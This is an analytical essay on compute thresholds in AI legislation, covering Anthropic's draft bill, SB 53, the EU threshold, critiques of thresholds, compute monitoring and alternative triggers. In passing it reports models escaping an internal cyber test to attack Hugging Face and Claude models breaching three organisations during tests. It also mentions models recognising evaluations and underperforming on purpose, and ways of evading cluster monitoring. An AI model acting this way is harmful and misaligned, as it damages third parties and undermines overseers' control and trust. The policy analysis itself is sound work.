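Anthropic later shared a draft bill based on the framework with a few congressional offices, and a version reached the press. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it on X on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

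Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks pointed out that 10²⁵ FLOP is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that the rules would therefore impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers, and that richer companies could absorb those costs more easily.

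A fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. But under the June framework, a company that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research would have no duties, however much compute it used. The objection about fixed costs therefore applies to small firms only if the draft bill weakens those conditions or a later amendment removes them.

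Sacks's claim that the bill would "eventually" reach many more companies is better supported. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30% utilisation and the 2024 price of $3.44 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $32 million. If hardware keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost will fall to about $4 million in five years, which many technology companies could afford. Coverage would then depend almost entirely on the financial conditions, and revenue of $500 million is not unusual for an established technology company.

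The number of companies covered also depends on how the law counts compute. Many companies fine-tune open models instead of training their own. If the total includes the open model's original training, as it does in SB 53's definition of a frontier model, a company with enough revenue could cross 10²⁵ FLOP while doing very little training itself. Anthropic's framework refers to models "requiring more than" 10²⁵ training FLOP but doesn't specify whether the original training counts. A clause limiting the duties to developers who used more compute than the threshold themselves, like the one SB 53 seems to contain, would address much of Sacks's concern without raising the threshold.

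The hundredfold gap he describes is also temporary. An ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ after 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, after 2.6 years at a factor of 6, or after 1.7 years at a factor of 16. A federal law could easily take a year or two to pass and come into force. If the aim is to cover abilities at today's frontier, a threshold that looks far too low for the models of 2026 may be about right by the time the law applies.

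Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has replied publicly to critics of the draft bill. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that it translates the June framework into legislative language and agreeing that parts of it could be improved. Cimino also addresses criticism of how far the bill would override state law. Anthropic says it wants to override state rules only narrowly and plans to revise the draft on this point, but thezvi still considers its position unacceptable.

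A federal threshold could affect California even if Congress left state law in place. SB 53 requires the yearly review to align with a federal definition where that fits the Act's purposes, so a federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would give the Department of Technology a reason to recommend the same number. That could lower California's threshold tenfold without the department having to estimate algorithmic progress.

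## Whether training compute still identifies the most dangerous models

A compute threshold can fail in two ways. A model below the threshold may be more capable than a model of the same date above it. Over several years, better methods may also let developers train a model with a dangerous ability using less compute than a fixed threshold. A threshold could separate this year's models perfectly and still be useless in three years, so evidence of one failure isn't evidence of the other.

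Both failures come from differences in method. Suppose two models used C₁ and C₂ FLOP, and their developers' methods have gains of g₁ and g₂ over a common reference. Model 1 is the more capable one only if

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} > \frac{g_2}{g_1}$$

Grok 4 used about five times as much training compute as GPT-5, but OpenAI's methods were roughly 11.5 times as efficient, which more than made up for the difference. An efficiency gap of that size wouldn't change which model ranks higher if their compute differed a thousandfold. A compute threshold is therefore better at separating huge training runs from small ones than at sorting the models close to it.

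### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler want officials to use training compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, and they don't claim that it measures danger well. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators could require some safeguards from the start, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. Heim and Koessler add that in a full set of AI rules, most requirements shouldn't depend on compute at all.

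A filter of this kind has to work early, and developers can estimate compute before training begins. They can't test a model until it exists or count its users until it is on sale. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to evade, because with a given set of methods, using less compute generally produces a weaker and less risky model. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as a gradual change across the whole field rather than as evasion by one developer.

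*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) covers the decisions that come after the filter. A risk threshold sets how much risk is acceptable, for example how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold describes an ability that a model shouldn't have without extra safeguards. Koessler et al. consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of risk are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

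The case for counting only pretraining compute is much weaker than it was. Heim and Koessler argued that fine-tuning used little compute, that scaling laws described only pretraining, and that recounting after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. Apart from a small robotics model, they knew of no model whose fine-tuning compute exceeded about 14% of its pretraining compute. Cursor's Composer 2.5 has since far exceeded that share, and researchers now publish scaling curves for reinforcement learning. Recounting after every round is still impractical, but counting only pretraining would now miss much of what makes some models capable.

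### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique of these rules, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models also keep overtaking larger ones. Llama 3 8B (2024) outperforms Falcon 180B (2023), which has 22 times as many parameters.

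Falcon and Llama differ less in training compute than in parameter count, because Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion. The 6 × N × D rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama, so Falcon used about 5 times as much compute. Because the two models came out in different years, the example is good evidence that a fixed amount of compute doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. It is only weak evidence on whether more compute means more capability among models released at the same time.

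Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but neglects what thresholds are for and misdescribes some existing rules. A threshold used as an initial filter can work even if compute is only loosely linked to risk, because a harmless model that crosses it can be exempted from further requirements after testing. This defence does not cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold, since the law may never require the tests that would reveal the danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that defining frontier AI too broadly would put unnecessary duties on relatively benign models. If crossing the threshold triggers only a notification and some tests, those duties are light, which is a reason to set it low.

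Hooker proposes thresholds that move with the models being released, along with an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would help single out the largest models each year. But it would rise as training runs grew, so models with abilities that were at the frontier only a few years earlier would no longer be subject to oversight. Algorithmic progress already allows such models to be trained with less compute than a fixed threshold specifies, and raising the threshold would exempt more of them.

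### More compute among models of one date

In 2025, ranking models by training compute no longer identified the most capable ones. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, in February. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which the article describes as the smaller model. GPT-4.5 was still ahead of Claude 3.6 Sonnet in general ability, scoring about 4 points more on Anthropic's capability index. But it scored below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, and well below o3.

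GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept increasing compute roughly a hundredfold with each generation, GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also wanted those chips for experiments and for serving users, and reasoning training offered a way to improve its models with less compute.

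Both causes could be temporary. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and once every leading company has adopted reasoning training, differences in compute should matter more again. The jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 may be an example. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an increase in training compute as a likely factor, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

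Models built by one developer with the same methods still improve with compute, as Meta's Llama families show. When two models come from different developers, a compute gap of less than about tenfold is a poor guide to which is more capable. This matters because the legal thresholds in Europe and California are only tenfold apart.

### Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP

The most important recent evidence is an announcement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less. These models included some that had advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, McCandlish argues that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent progress came from algorithms. *backslashN's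 Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes post-training.

If this is right, California's threshold misses several of the world's most capable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53's drafters could reasonably assume that those few would be the most dangerous, but the disclosure undermines that assumption.

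McCandlish's statement also omits the models' names and compute totals, so a model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one at 10²⁵ would both fit it. He referred only to released models and said "most", so the exceptions could include the strongest ones. It is also unclear whether the totals include the compute Anthropic used to generate synthetic data or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the base model of Mythos 5. If so, a developer without that base model could not repeat Opus 4.8's training with the same compute.

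Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. His revised guesses show how easily an outsider's estimate can move. He originally assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. He now thinks 450 billion and 60 are possible:

$$6 \times (6.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

$$6 \times (4.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.7 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7.3 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

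Two changes reduce the total by a factor of 4, which puts it below California's threshold, and no outsider could have ruled these changes out. Nesov made them partly to fit Anthropic's announcement, so the lower figure isn't independent support for the announcement.

Estimates for the largest Claude models conflict even more. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Forecasting AI Futures quotes, speculates that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total compute. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. Both estimates could be consistent with McCandlish's statement if Mythos and Fable are the exceptions. David Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for leading models may also describe such exceptions, in which case it is a poor guide to the typical frontier model.

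Anyone estimating a training run's compute from a company's chips has to assume what share of the chips the run used, for how long, and in which number format. Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that the newer Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. The compute total for the same Rubin chips running for the same time can therefore differ more than fourfold depending on the number format.

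McCandlish also has an interest in the conclusion, because Anthropic supports a federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and its claim to train more efficiently than its competitors makes it look good. But he acknowledges that publishing the figure hurts Anthropic competitively, and he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He can't see competitors' figures, so the disclosure is direct evidence only about Anthropic.

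This evidence counts only against a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. On Nesov's lower estimate, the Opus 4 models would still exceed the European threshold by a factor of seven.

### Dangerous abilities below the thresholds

Pho reports that California judged the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, not to meet SB 53's narrow standard for reporting an incident. McCandlish instead attributes the attack's escape from regulation to the 10²⁶ threshold, but the public record suggests the reporting standard was the cause. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, OpenAI identified GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype as among the models involved but did not disclose how much compute was used to train them. If they were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a low enough threshold would have covered them, but the attack would still not have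 counted as a reportable incident.

Anthropic's own incidents fit his argument better. In July the company disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, Opus 4.7 carried out real cyberattacks while falling outside California's definition. This rests on an outsider's guess about its compute. The breaches show a serious ability, though they fell far short of the catastrophes the law is meant to prevent.

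Below 10²⁵ FLOP the evidence is more reassuring, though older. Many strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, fall in this range, although Llama 3.1 405B is above it:

| Open-weight model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Relative to the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times above |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | Slightly below |
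| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times below |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 7.8 × 10²³ | 13 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 times below |

The totals for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 come from the 6 × N × D rule. For DeepSeek-V3, N counts only the active parameters. None of the totals includes a teacher model's compute.

To test how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP assuming 30% utilisation. In mid-2025, that much compute didn't seem to be enough for the abilities that worried OpenAI most. If efficiency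 has since improved 6-fold a year, a developer could now match that model with less than a fifth of the compute, or train a considerably stronger one with the same amount.

A model that designs biological sequences can also be dangerous, even if it can do little else, which is why the 2023 executive order set a threshold for such models a thousand times lower than its general one. Heim and Koessler leave cases like these partly to other regulation.

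### When a head start protects

When an ability takes less compute to train, every developer benefits, including those already ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford to train a model of a given performance, from a performance effect, where each developer gets better performance from its existing budget. The developers that spend the most on compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

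Suppose one developer can use 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run and another can use 10²⁴. If their compute budgets stay fixed and efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the smaller developer can reproduce the larger one's present model after 6.3 years. This takes 3.9 years if efficiency grows 6-fold a year and 2.5 years if it grows 16-fold. If the smaller developer's budget also grows 5-fold a year, the three times fall to 2.6, 2.0 and 1.6 years. By then the larger developer may have trained a far more capable model.

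That lead protects the public when the outcome depends on relative ability. If the leading models can find flaws in widely used software, its makers can fix them before weaker models learn to exploit them. This requires the leading developers to cooperate and everyone else to act quickly, and old equipment that nobody updates stays vulnerable.

A lead in capability protects much less when the harm depends on an absolute level of ability. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. The better model may help to design a vaccine, but somebody still has to manufacture and distribute it. The lead also disappears if someone steals the leading model or its developer releases it openly, and distillation can shorten it. Nor does the lead offer any protection if the leading developer's own model escapes control.

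Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers who spend the most on compute should test for new dangers and share what they find, while governments prepare for dangerous abilities to spread. A compute threshold near the frontier can apply to those developers, but it doesn't cover the smaller ones who later develop the same abilities with less compute.

Anthropic's disclosure complicates the argument but doesn't refute it. A company can spend heavily on compute without putting much of it into any one training run, because it also needs chips for experiments and reinforcement learning environments. McCandlish himself calls compute an important foundation for AI research. The biggest spenders may still have an advantage, but the size of the final training run has become a less reliable indicator of it.

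### Monitoring large clusters

Some proposals for international control depend on compute much more than current laws do. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, describes an agreement under which states would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and track the production of AI chips. They would also move every cluster above a certain size into data centres that inspectors can monitor, but smaller clusters would not be inspected. The plan works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models below the limit are harmless.

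Algorithmic progress attacks both conditions. On the monitored clusters, states have to lower the limit so that permitted training runs stay harmless. On the unmonitored ones, there is no limit that anyone can enforce, so states must also reduce the size of cluster they leave alone. An H100 running for a year at 30% utilisation performs about 9.5 × 10²¹ operations. For an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, that gives the following times before a cluster of a given size could reach it in a year of training:

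| Yearly fall in compute | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 5.0 years | 9.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |

Such calculations assume that the model is trained on a single cluster. Distributed training, in which several sites work on the same model, would let a group combine many small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though he notes that capable groups might evade the providers' monitoring.

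He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. He therefore thinks a pause of more than a few months would also require restrictions on research. These restrictions would be easier to enforce because fairly few people can advance the frontier, but much harder to enforce if AI systems can do the research.

A trained model is even harder to contain. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the model takes only a few. According to *The Closing Window*, the parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte. They would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, so people could still run such a model without monitoring even if unmonitored clusters of more than 16 chips were banned.

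backslashN sees Anthropic's figure as bad news for agreements of this kind. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter infers that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers thought, so any pause would have to end sooner. If a dangerous model takes 4 times less compute than they assumed, the time available shrinks by about 15 months at a 3-fold yearly gain, or 9 months at a 6-fold one.

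Nesov disagrees about how urgent this is. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and 2026 methods are 3 times as efficient as the ones used to train it, reproducing it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 10,600 H100s running for a year, or 42,000 for three months, which is hard to hide. On those assumptions, monitoring could still stop someone from secretly reproducing Fable 5, although the margin is shrinking.

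### Other triggers

Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities, risk estimates and effective compute are all better indicators of danger than raw compute. They reject them as first filters because they are harder to measure, especially early on. Every alternative has a weakness of its own:

| Trigger | Earliest use | Dangerous models it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient, distilled or specialised ones |
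| Capability index | After training | Specialised ones, and ones that underperform on purpose |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | After training, or at checkpoints during it | Ones whose abilities the tests fail to bring out |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Before training | Those of small or new developers |
| Number of users | After release | Ones that few people use, or that only the developer uses |

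A capability index would have covered Anthropic's models whatever their training compute, but it is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its trigger at 155, regulators couldn't tell whether the model was covered. The interval is as wide as six months of recent frontier progress, or a more than fivefold difference in training compute at the average value of k in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. An index also measures general ability, so a model that excels only at designing proteins would score very low. A limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposes, can apply earlier but misses most gains from reinforcement learning.

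Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. But a model may fail a test only because the testers used a poor scaffold or too little computation per answer. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Nobody can test every model thoroughly, so a law still needs an easier way to choose which developers must run the tests. Testing can also be dangerous. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal test of their cyber abilities, so a rule that applied only after tests had revealed an ability would have come too late for that incident.

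Rules based on a developer's size are easy to apply, and they don't become outdated as training becomes more efficient. They cover companies rather than models, which helps when a company's most capable model isn't its largest. But if size is measured by sales, they miss a new company with plenty of investment and no sales. Anthropic's federal proposal would cover such a company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The Michigan bill that Reason Foundation describes has much lower thresholds. At 30% utilisation and $3.44 per chip-hour, its $5 million threshold for a single model buys only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the bill would cover models well below the EU's compute threshold, but only from companies that also meet its yearly spending threshold.

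Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered large models regardless of their risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after the veto, recommends considering risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" as well as its size (Jackson, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, 2025). The footprint, which is roughly how widely people use the model, helps identify models whose faults would affect many people, but a dangerous model that its developer used only for its own research would have almost no footprint.

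A newer proposal, from Newsom's expert panel in November 2026, would have companies disclose every quarter what share of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it considered the risk unacceptable. This would address McCandlish's argument that rules should consider how fast AI is speeding up research, which the compute of a single training run doesn't measure. But Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the law would have to define AI research so that companies couldn't simply relabel it. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the recommendations but didn't mention the cap.

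How a law combines its triggers can matter as much as the triggers themselves. SB 53 ties most duties to both compute and revenue, so a dangerous model escapes them if either condition isn't met. Anthropic easily meets the revenue condition, but a Claude model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP isn't a frontier model under the Act. The EU's rules instead cover a model if it exceeds the compute threshold or if the Commission designates it. This catches more of the dangerous models, provided the Commission learns about them in time.
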